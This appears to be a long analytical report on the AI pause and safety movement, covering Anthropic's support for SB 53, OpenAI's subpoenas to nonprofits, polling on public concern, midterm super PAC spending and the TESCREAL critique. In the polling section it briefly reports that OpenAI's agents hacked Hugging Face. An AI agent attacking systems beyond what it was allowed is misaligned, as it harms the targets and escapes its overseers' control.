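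Anthropic is the exception, since it was the only leading laboratory to endorse SB 53. The law may well suit Anthropic, which already published much of what SB 53 requires and so had less to change than its rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that critics still accuse the safety movement of promoting regulation that favours Anthropic. The company replied that good governance needs more scrutiny of all AI companies, itself included. It is therefore fair to suspect regulatory capture in Anthropic's support for moderate rules, but the suspicion is much weaker for groups that want to stop Anthropic from building its next model.

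### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI is the only company to have used legal powers to find out who was behind its critics. Musk had offered $97.4 billion to buy it and had sued it, arguing that it was abandoning its nonprofit mission by becoming a more conventional business. Several nonprofits objected to the same restructuring, and in August 2025 OpenAI began sending them subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony. A man from Smoking Gun Investigations came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma. A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, while he was at dinner with his wife.

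*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven organisations had said by 20 October that they were on the list. The article appeared in the Verge, which has hosted Tarbell fellows.

| Recipient | What it does | What OpenAI asked for, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | regulation group, co-sponsor of SB 53 | funding; messages about SB 53 and its effect on OpenAI |
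| The Midas Project | watchdog with one employee, Johnston | every donor, with dates and amounts; records on OpenAI's structure |
| Future of Life Institute | campaign group | "quite broad" requests, according to its director |
| San Francisco Foundation | local grant-maker | links to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta; everything on OpenAI's structure |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | legal nonprofit | messages about SB 1047 and AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring |
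| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | opponent of the restructuring | not public |
| Ekō | campaigns against corporate abuses | not public |

Calvin, Johnston and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, also received subpoenas in their own names. FLI is the only group in the table that campaigns to slow AI development. Most of the others objected to OpenAI's legal structure or wanted rules for AI companies, and neither position requires halting development.

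Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest against the company. He said that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, that service by a sheriff is standard procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, wanted to know whether the groups' backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors.

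The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Encode formally replied that Musk did not fund it, so it would hand over nothing. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI had not responded. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked about Musk, the answer would have been "man I wish". The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, which OpenAI could have learned from the group's public tax form.

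One clue that OpenAI relied on turned out to be a coincidence. The chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that the street had once been called Tesla Street and that Musk knew nothing about it.

O'Leary's question was still a good one, and part of the answer for Encode was already public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant to Encode in 2025, mostly with money from Tallinn, who owns shares in Anthropic. The fund publishes its recommendations, so OpenAI could have found this financial link to a competitor without a subpoena. FLI has given Musk's AI company a failing grade for safety despite its old link to him. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which received no subpoena, made a similar point about the wider movement, much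 of which criticises Musk's company.

Asking who paid a group can be a proper way to test whether it is a front, but asking for a list of everyone it has talked to goes much further. Johnston said the request would have covered journalists, congressional offices, former employees and members of the public. The Midas Project had used confidential sources in a long report on OpenAI, and the list would have identified them to the company. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that he found it really hard to see how the groups' funding mattered to the lawsuit, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal costs.

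The subpoenas did some damage even to groups that handed over nothing. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, but insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one of them because of the dispute. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously. OpenAI also lost some goodwill among its own staff. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company must not become a frightening power.

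The inquiry produced little in court. In August 2025 the magistrate judge in Musk's case said the court was reconsidering part of the discovery it had allowed, after seeing how much OpenAI was seeking. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that at the end of the month the judge ruled that further inquiries into Musk's bid, and any role Meta had played in it, must wait. That order did not settle the subpoenas to the nonprofits, and FLI received one five weeks later. There is no known ruling on whether the groups had to comply.

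In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk himself, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported. By late May OpenAI had won at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). No public evidence shows that Musk paid any of the seven groups to oppose the restructuring.

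### Letters about foreign influence

On 21 July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign interference in American AI policy. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), relies on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, party or other foreign "principal" to register. The signatories asked whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should have registered, and whether nonprofits were concealing funding they had received from hostile governments.

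They named Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in China and funds left-wing organisations, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which they described as his network's political arm. They were concerned about opposition to data centres and to limits on the export of American technology. They did not name PauseAI, FLI, ControlAI or any other campaign group, or mention a pause or superintelligence.

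The signatories took most of their evidence from two reports published in May and June by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin. The first described Chinese and Russian state media criticising American data centres and export controls while their own governments invest heavily in AI. It also described foreign-linked money reaching nonprofits active in debates about energy and data centres. The second accused the Party for Socialism and Liberation of leading a national campaign against the American AI supply chain. The signatories also cited an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations, Fox News articles about a grand jury investigation of Singham's funding, and testimony to Congress.

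Some of this may be true, but state media can praise a protest without paying for it, and a data centre's neighbours may object to its noise whatever Beijing thinks. The people who fund work on AI risk oppose China's position on export controls. Luke Muehlhauser counts the controls on advanced chips among the achievements of people working on AI risk, and PauseAI's proposed treaty would have inspectors track chips everywhere, including in China.

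Gooden had made similar accusations before. *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, a list kept by ICNL, a legal organisation concerned about the law's effect on civil liberties, shows that in 2020 he asked for an inquiry into environmental groups and foreign money, and that he later joined another letter about climate charities and China. Senator Tom Cotton also wrote about Singham and data centres, and acknowledged that nobody in the network had yet been charged under the Act.

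Opponents of data centres face accusations from several sides. *Fake MAGA?*, an article by Berrien in the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, accused Humans First of posing as a conservative group. It cited one organiser's work for a climate movement, another's campaigning for Kamala Harris, and the group's use of website software made for progressive causes. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the conservative Tea Party movement. A group with support from both parties would have a mixed staff, so these facts can't show whether Humans First is a coalition or is only posing as conservative.

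Only one letter on ICNL's list concerns an organisation close to the campaign groups. In it, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee, asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, had registered as a foreign agent. He argued that a British organisation is a foreign principal by definition, and that the centre had done political work by co-hosting an AI safety conference in San Francisco and commenting on federal policy. By that reasoning, ControlAI in London and the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI could face the same question about their American activities. Being asked whether they had registered would not be evidence that a foreign state controls them.

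The claim that China is behind the campaigners themselves appears in commentary. Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, notes that FLI was involved in a Capitol event where Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with Chinese professors, that it offered a fellowship on US–China AI governance, and that a Chinese researcher endorsed its "Human Statement". Greenfield adds that PauseAI US belongs to a coalition that wants a US–China treaty.

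All of these contacts were public, and Greenfield alleges no payment. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, endorsed the same statement. Anyone who wants a treaty that binds China has to talk to Chinese experts, just as Americans negotiating nuclear arms limits had to talk to Soviet experts. A critic can still argue that a pause would help China if Beijing signed the treaty and then cheated, but that is an objection to the policy and doesn't depend on who funds the campaigners.

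## What polls, experiments and campaign spending show about public opinion

David Sacks claims that propaganda taught Americans to distrust AI. If campaigners created that distrust, it should have grown as they spent more. Since November 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans nearly the same question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *Wave 195* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in the first survey, 38% in December 2022 and 52% by August 2023. The figure has barely moved since, and was again 52% in June 2026, in a sample of 3,488 adults.

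The whole rise therefore came within about eight months. ChatGPT had been out for two weeks when that period began and was famous by the end. FLI published its pause letter in March 2023, and the heads of the leading companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May. PauseAI was less than three months old at the time of the August survey, and ControlAI had only just started, so spending by either group can't explain the rise. The letter and the statement cost very little and got enormous press coverage, and they may well have contributed. Pew's figures can't separate their effect from that of the chatbots, because the letter, the statement and the spread of chatbots all came between the same two surveys.

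Nirit Weiss-Blatt's running total of spending on extinction risk rose from half a billion dollars at the end of 2023 to more than $1 billion by November 2025. Pew's surveys put concern about AI at 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025, so the additional spending brought no increase that Pew could detect.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which draws on polling with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. On this measure, concern fell while the money was arriving. That makes it hard to believe, as Sacks could argue, that the spending stopped concern from falling as people got used to chatbots.

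The 2026 rise was steepest among adults under 30. In 2024, 27% of them thought AI did more harm than good, and in 2026, 47% did. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% over the past year. People at the start of their careers have an obvious reason to worry about that, with or without campaign advertising.

### Too fast, slower, or stop

Neither series includes a question about whether AI development should slow down. Pollsters who do ask usually find a majority in favour, but its size depends heavily on the answer options they offer.

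Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which 1,001 registered voters chose between developing AI carefully, to manage its risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. The following month Fox's pollsters asked whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, at the right pace or too slowly, and 60% answered "too quickly", according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. One question concerns development and the other use, but most of the twenty-point gap probably comes from the middle option. When a question has only two answers, few people want to choose the one that sounds reckless, and everyone else is counted as a supporter of caution. The Axios Harris poll of 2025 also offered two answers, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want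 Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress.

In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter rules for AI, hired YouGov to survey 1,001 Americans. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Support for caution was higher than in most neutral polls, but lower than in polls by Fox and Axios that offered only two answers. Neither Fox nor Axios campaigns for a pause.

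Three further polls offered a middle option. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a set of slides from the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, draws on surveys of several thousand people each.

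| Poll | Date | Answers offered | Slower, or "too fast" | Faster, or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | 2023 | slow down or speed up; 20% chose neither | 72% | 8% |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | two | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | two | about 80% | about 20% |
| Fox News | January 2026 | three | 60% | 6% |
| Blue Rose Research | January 2026 | three, or "not sure" | 57% | 2% |
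| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | three, or "not sure" | 63% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | three | 64% | 8% |

The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast differs by only one point between Pew's poll and AP-NORC's, even though in the time between them OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and four company heads spoke in favour of slowing down. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and 16% did. Of the rest, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Still, these figures show no sign that the summer's news shifted public opinion.

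Small changes in wording can affect poll results. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9 to 11 May, 71% thought AI was advancing too fast, and a somewhat lower share thought so three weeks later in reply to a similar question. When Blue Rose asked people whether they were optimistic about the long-term impact of AI on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence", 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

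The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually sides with the industry, attacked the Blue Rose survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It objected that the survey made people choose between helping workers, "even if" that limited tech companies' profits, and letting the companies profit "while eliminating jobs". This is a fair criticism, and we can learn little from the 58% who chose the workers. ITIF also complained that Blue Rose buried the nearly even split on optimism and led with the finding that 69% thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. That complaint is weaker, because both results are on the same slide. ITIF accepts that the underlying anxieties are real.

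Fewer people support stopping AI development, as the campaign groups demand, than slowing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken a little over a week after Coxon resigned. Most wanted AI development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with the United States slowing down alone.

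Campaigners get more support when polls ask about superintelligence. FLI commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that finished on 5 October 2025, shortly before FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence. FLI reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This is consistent with the CBS result, since a person can want to keep today's chatbots and still not want superhuman AI. Because the 64% combines people who would wait with people who would never allow it, FLI can fairly cite the figure in support of a conditional ban, but Stop AI can't cite it in support of the permanent ban it wants.

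### How much voters care

Lawmakers care more about which issues would change people's votes than about how people answer polls. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, placing it eleventh of sixteen issues. That share was 54% among Democratic supporters and 34% among Republican supporters.

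That 44% looks large because people could call every issue on the list very important. When the magazine The Argument let voters name their two top issues, 6% named AI, and 25% thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as important. After the election, the Republican firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). All three figures can be right because each question was more restrictive than the last.

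Shor's data show when the salience of AI rose quickly. At the start of 2026 Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, though it had risen more than any other over the previous year. In September, after Coxon's resignation, Shor wrote that it had gained as much in one week as in that whole year. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the post and a reply in which Shor said AI now ranked 22nd, roughly level with crime. News caused the jump, as no campaign group bought anything that week that could explain it.

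The groups did help to spread the news, however. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that Coxon decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at nonprofits, some with funders connected to effective altruism, quickly amplified his posts. Supporters of faster AI development call this a coordinated plot. Grants can affect opinion through this kind of amplification without any advertising, and a comparison of dates would miss it. But much the same network was in place when Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and when Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic a year later, and neither announcement had nearly as much effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the difference was due to what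 people had already seen that year, above all the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's solution to a famous problem in mathematics.

Shor also reported that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants strong AI rules, got similar results when it surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio with the polling firm Data for Progress. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* gives the shares who agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to human survival as 65%, 61% and 60%. Both questions are easy to agree with because they use the word "could", so even a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say yes.

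Voters have opposed the industry most clearly in local ballot contests over data centres, where Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41. But residents had electricity bills and construction sites to think about, so these results don't show that they opposed superintelligence. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same panel that the voters he met weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Campaigners for a pause didn't create that feeling, though they can try to build on it.

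### Experiments on messages

Controlled experiments can measure the effect of a single message, which surveys can't, because researchers decide at random who sees it. Critics of the campaign groups often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is doing now, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

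The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more than extinction throughout. This is good evidence against the argument that warnings about extinction distract the public from present harms. But lawmakers and journalists have limited time, and the experiments don't show whether a hearing on extinction displaces a hearing on bias.

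The experiments also show that such messages can raise concern, which gives Sacks's theory a mechanism. As an invented example, suppose a message raises concern by 5 points among people who see it, a campaign reaches a fifth of adults, and half the effect lasts until the next survey. National concern then rises by half a point, which Pew's survey couldn't detect because its margin of error is 1.8 points. Even if every adult saw the message and the effect never faded, concern would rise by only 5 points, and Pew recorded a 14-point rise in 2023. A single message would have to be far more persuasive than the one in this example to explain that rise, which is why ControlAI's advertising plan depends on repetition.

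Raising concern also does not always lead people to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries on competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take part in political action. They also reduced support for the most extreme petitions. The messages concerned jobs and incomes, so the result may not carry over to messages about extinction. If it does, it is a problem for groups that ask people to write to their representatives. PauseAI's September sign-ups suggest the opposite, but people who fill in a form on a campaign's website are not a random sample.

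Political parties have tested messages about AI. Blue Rose combined experiments on more than 1,000 short videos, made between January 2025 and March 2026, and measured how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI did better than those on any other topic. One script claimed that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promised a guaranteed job to anyone who lost theirs to AI. ITIF pointed out that no credible research supports that figure. The results give candidates a reason of their own to attack AI companies, and the most effective attack in the experiments was about work and didn't mention extinction.

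### Election money

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections, and money from the AI industry dominated both. Each included super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025, with more than $140 million committed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others. The network wants one light set of federal rules in place of state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Republican Chris Stewart, then founded Public First Action, a lobbying nonprofit with three allied super PACs, to oppose it. Public First Action wants companies to disclose more about their most powerful models, supports export controls on chips, and opposes federal attempts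 to override state AI laws.

Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the group had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic said the group could not use the February donation for election advertisements.

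None of this money supports a campaign for a pause. Public First Action does not ask for a halt, which would badly damage its largest donor, Anthropic. Anthropic's roughly $40 million is about 26 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund allotted to PauseAI in 2026. This spending supports the suspicion that Anthropic is buying regulation much better than the protest groups' records do, because the company paid directly, in large sums, for rules it already says it can accept.

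The final totals come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* republished.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light federal rules that override state laws | stricter oversight, with state laws left in place |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54m | more than $63m |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
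| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted. The group backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, which makes its 85% success rate hard to compare with Public First's 59%. Public First's spending figure comes from the group itself. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis of federal filings by The Intercept, which found that the two networks together had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. The higher totals probably include issue advertising, which groups can leave out of their filings when it doesn't ask for a vote.

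The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. It is hard to tell how much AI affected the result.

These committees can't have created the public's distrust of AI, since the older one appeared two years after Pew recorded the rise in distrust. They also hardly tried to change opinion about AI. Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects that voters cared about, such as immigration, even if that meant not mentioning AI. Public First ran an advertisement praising a Republican senator's work on children's online safety.

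If anything, public opinion changed the campaign spending. According to The Intercept's analysis, both networks largely stopped spending after the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The industry's side also lost donors. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said in October that he would not give again. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

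Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose.

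## What textual and field studies show about a shared ideology

Grant records can't settle whether the campaign groups serve an ideology, because people can hold the same beliefs without being paid to. Scholars who make this charge look at what people in the movement write, where they learned it and which older movements taught similar ideas. The best-known version of the charge comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once helped lead Google's AI ethics research, and Émile Torres, the philosopher who appeared on Stop AI's podcast. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven beliefs and communities that, in their view, drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Torres was then curating a series of articles on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a conversation between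 them.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as spotting tumours in X-rays, against that task, but can't test AGI this way because nobody has defined what it should and shouldn't do. They then ask why companies want to build something they can't show to be safe, and attribute this to the beliefs of the people who founded and financed the field. The table lists the seven components, and its last column gives a judgement about whether the case for halting AI depends on each one.

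| Component | What its followers hold | Does the case for a halt need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | people should use technology to exceed human limits such as ageing | no |
| Extropianism | people should settle space and create or become new kinds of mind | no |
| Singularitarianism | humans will soon create a superhuman intelligence | partly, since such a machine must be possible |
| Cosmism | much the same as extropianism | no |
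| Rationalism | people can learn to reason and decide better | no |
| Effective altruism | evidence and calculation should guide efforts to do good | no |
| Longtermism | effects on the far future are among the most important things in ethics | only if the risk is tiny |

Gebru and Torres trace these beliefs to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Jaiswal's summary of their paper, they describe two waves of it. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century tried to change whole populations through selective breeding and forced sterilisation. Later, genetic technology seemed to offer individuals and parents control over human traits. The two periods are connected by the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia,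 which publishes a guide to the paper, dates the organised transhumanist movement to the late 1980s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both wrote on the extropians' email list when they were young. Yudkowsky later started the rationalist community, and Bostrom's work on extinction became a foundation of longtermism. Gebru and Torres also see continuity in ideas, because eugenicists ranked people by intelligence and superintelligence extends that scale past the cleverest human.

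Enthusiasts for AGI expect it to cure diseases, end poverty and carry minds to the stars, while the people who fear it expect extinction. Gebru and Torres think both camps want the same future and disagree mainly about the chance of reaching it. Torres calls their quarrel a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival doctrines about the end of the world, within one futuristic faith, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, restates the argument. It acknowledges that members of the bundle have at times asked for a stop, but holds that fear of the apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". That is a good description of why Anthropic's founders started a company, but it can't describe PauseAI or Stop AI, which want nobody to develop AGI.

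Gebru and Torres finish by urging researchers to abandon AGI and build systems with defined tasks. In practice, this is close to PauseAI's proposed treaty, which would exempt narrow systems.

### Torres and the call for a moratorium

Torres identified as a transhumanist, longtermist and effective altruist for about a decade, and wrote for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) before 2017. Torres says FLI pushed them out and took down their articles after Torres turned against it and argued for ideas such as a moratorium on AI. FLI has since called for a pause itself.

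Torres still supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, which is also what Stop AI demands. A person can therefore reject all seven components of TESCREAL and still want AI development to stop, so the demand for a halt is poor evidence that someone holds the ideology. This doesn't refute the TESCREAL argument, which is mainly about why companies build AGI.

Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that Torres's position is inconsistent. Torres has attacked Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries building dangerous AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan does not see how anyone could enforce Torres's own moratorium without a similar threat. Inspections and trade sanctions might be enough for most countries, but Torres and MIRI face the same enforcement problem.

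### Objections to the bundle

Gebru and Torres's argument is weakest where it traces a line of descent from eugenics. Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and that does not make conservationists eugenicists. They are more convincing when they point to old attitudes that survive. In June 2024 the Guardian reported on a conference at the rationalists' venue in Berkeley that drew a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and speakers with racist connections. The people who ran or attended that event bear some responsibility for it, but PauseAI's volunteers in Utrecht or Leeds do not.

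Two other critics, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes of the technological left, called the concept a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." The philosopher Seth Lazar said the account is highly polemical and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

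Brennan partly defends the idea of a shared ideology. Republicans and Democrats would look very similar to a medieval peasant, since both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws. In the same way, Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay kills people, both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. A name for those shared assumptions helps outsiders follow the argument. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the beliefs as accepting them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI but find space colonies silly.

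Campaigners don't need longtermism, the part of the ideology that critics most often attribute to them, to justify making AI risk a priority. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of killing them all amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly as many as died in the Second World War, without counting anyone not yet born. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss among the living would be eight people, and only the trillions who might live later could make the danger a priority. Campaigners believe the risk is large and near. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, above all whether AI could cause extinction within a few decades, and that the philosophy hardly matters.

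The same distinction is a problem for *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a study of the stories that companies and investors tell about AGI. It treats Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" as a longtermist obligation. But the deaths he lists come from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and many of the people who would die are alive now. Both sides count lives and compare totals, but so do health economists and road engineers.

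### How the AI safety community shares its beliefs

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), a second paper in *First Monday*, examines how people come to hold such views. Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied what the community makes and runs at four sites: online community-building (web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

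They open with an imagined student interested in the ethics of computing. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and decides to work on the dangers of AI. The student then gets a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Eventually the student realises that the community behind these decisions also influences how industry, universities, the media and governments think about AI.

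Ahmed and colleagues conclude that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Forums and career advisers bring in newcomers, who write the forecasts and papers that the next newcomers read. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence the debate. Ahmed and colleagues warn against mistaking repetition of a view for confirmation of it. For example, an official who consults a forecaster, a think tank and a company researcher may think that three independent people have reached the same view, when all three learned it in the same community.

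Money can speed up the cycle. Ahmed and colleagues say that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund helped bring these ideas into the mainstream in 2022. The fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI, in either direction. Closed sects don't usually pay people to challenge their beliefs, but the fund chose the question and the starting estimates, so entrants had to argue in its terms. The fund collapsed with FTX two months after announcing the competition.

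The study has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and left out neighbouring ones, such as AI ethics researchers, who study bias and other present harms. Climate scientists and public health specialists also have student societies, career advice, forecasts and prizes. AI ethics is also inward-looking. In a network of more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, researchers connect mostly with others in their own field, and the links between the two fields are fragile.

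*First Monday* published both papers in the same special issue, "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power", according to the bibliography dblp. Different teams wrote them, but the editors were already looking for ideologies, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. One of the first LessWrong commenters on Ahmed's paper disliked its large blocks of text and couldn't find the main takeaway.

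Some people close to the movement also worry about its insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world avoided the drawbacks of universities but perhaps also lost some of the strengths.

Ahmed's later criticism fits the campaign groups less well. The podcast Computer Says Maybe summarises it as claiming that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains AI safety, and that much of the field comes out of American hostility to China. The claim about China could apply to people who want democracies to reach superintelligence first, but PauseAI wants a treaty that includes China. Ahmed's four sites also did not include protest or lobbying, and PauseAI was less than a year old when the paper came out. The study is good evidence about the professional field from which many campaigners came, but only indirect evidence about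 the campaigns.

### AlgorithmWatch's criticisms

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, objects more to the reasoning than to its origins. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but see three weaknesses in how longtermists and effective altruists discuss them.

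The first is technological determinism. If everyone assumes superintelligence is coming, the only question left is how to make it behave, and citizens never get to ask which kinds of AI they want or who should build them. This is a fair criticism of company heads who announce AGI as a matter of engineering. But Loi and colleagues also cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which called for shutting down all large training runs, as a pessimistic example of determinism. Yudkowsky thinks disaster will follow if nobody intervenes, and he would have no reason to ask governments to stop superintelligence if he thought it was inevitable.

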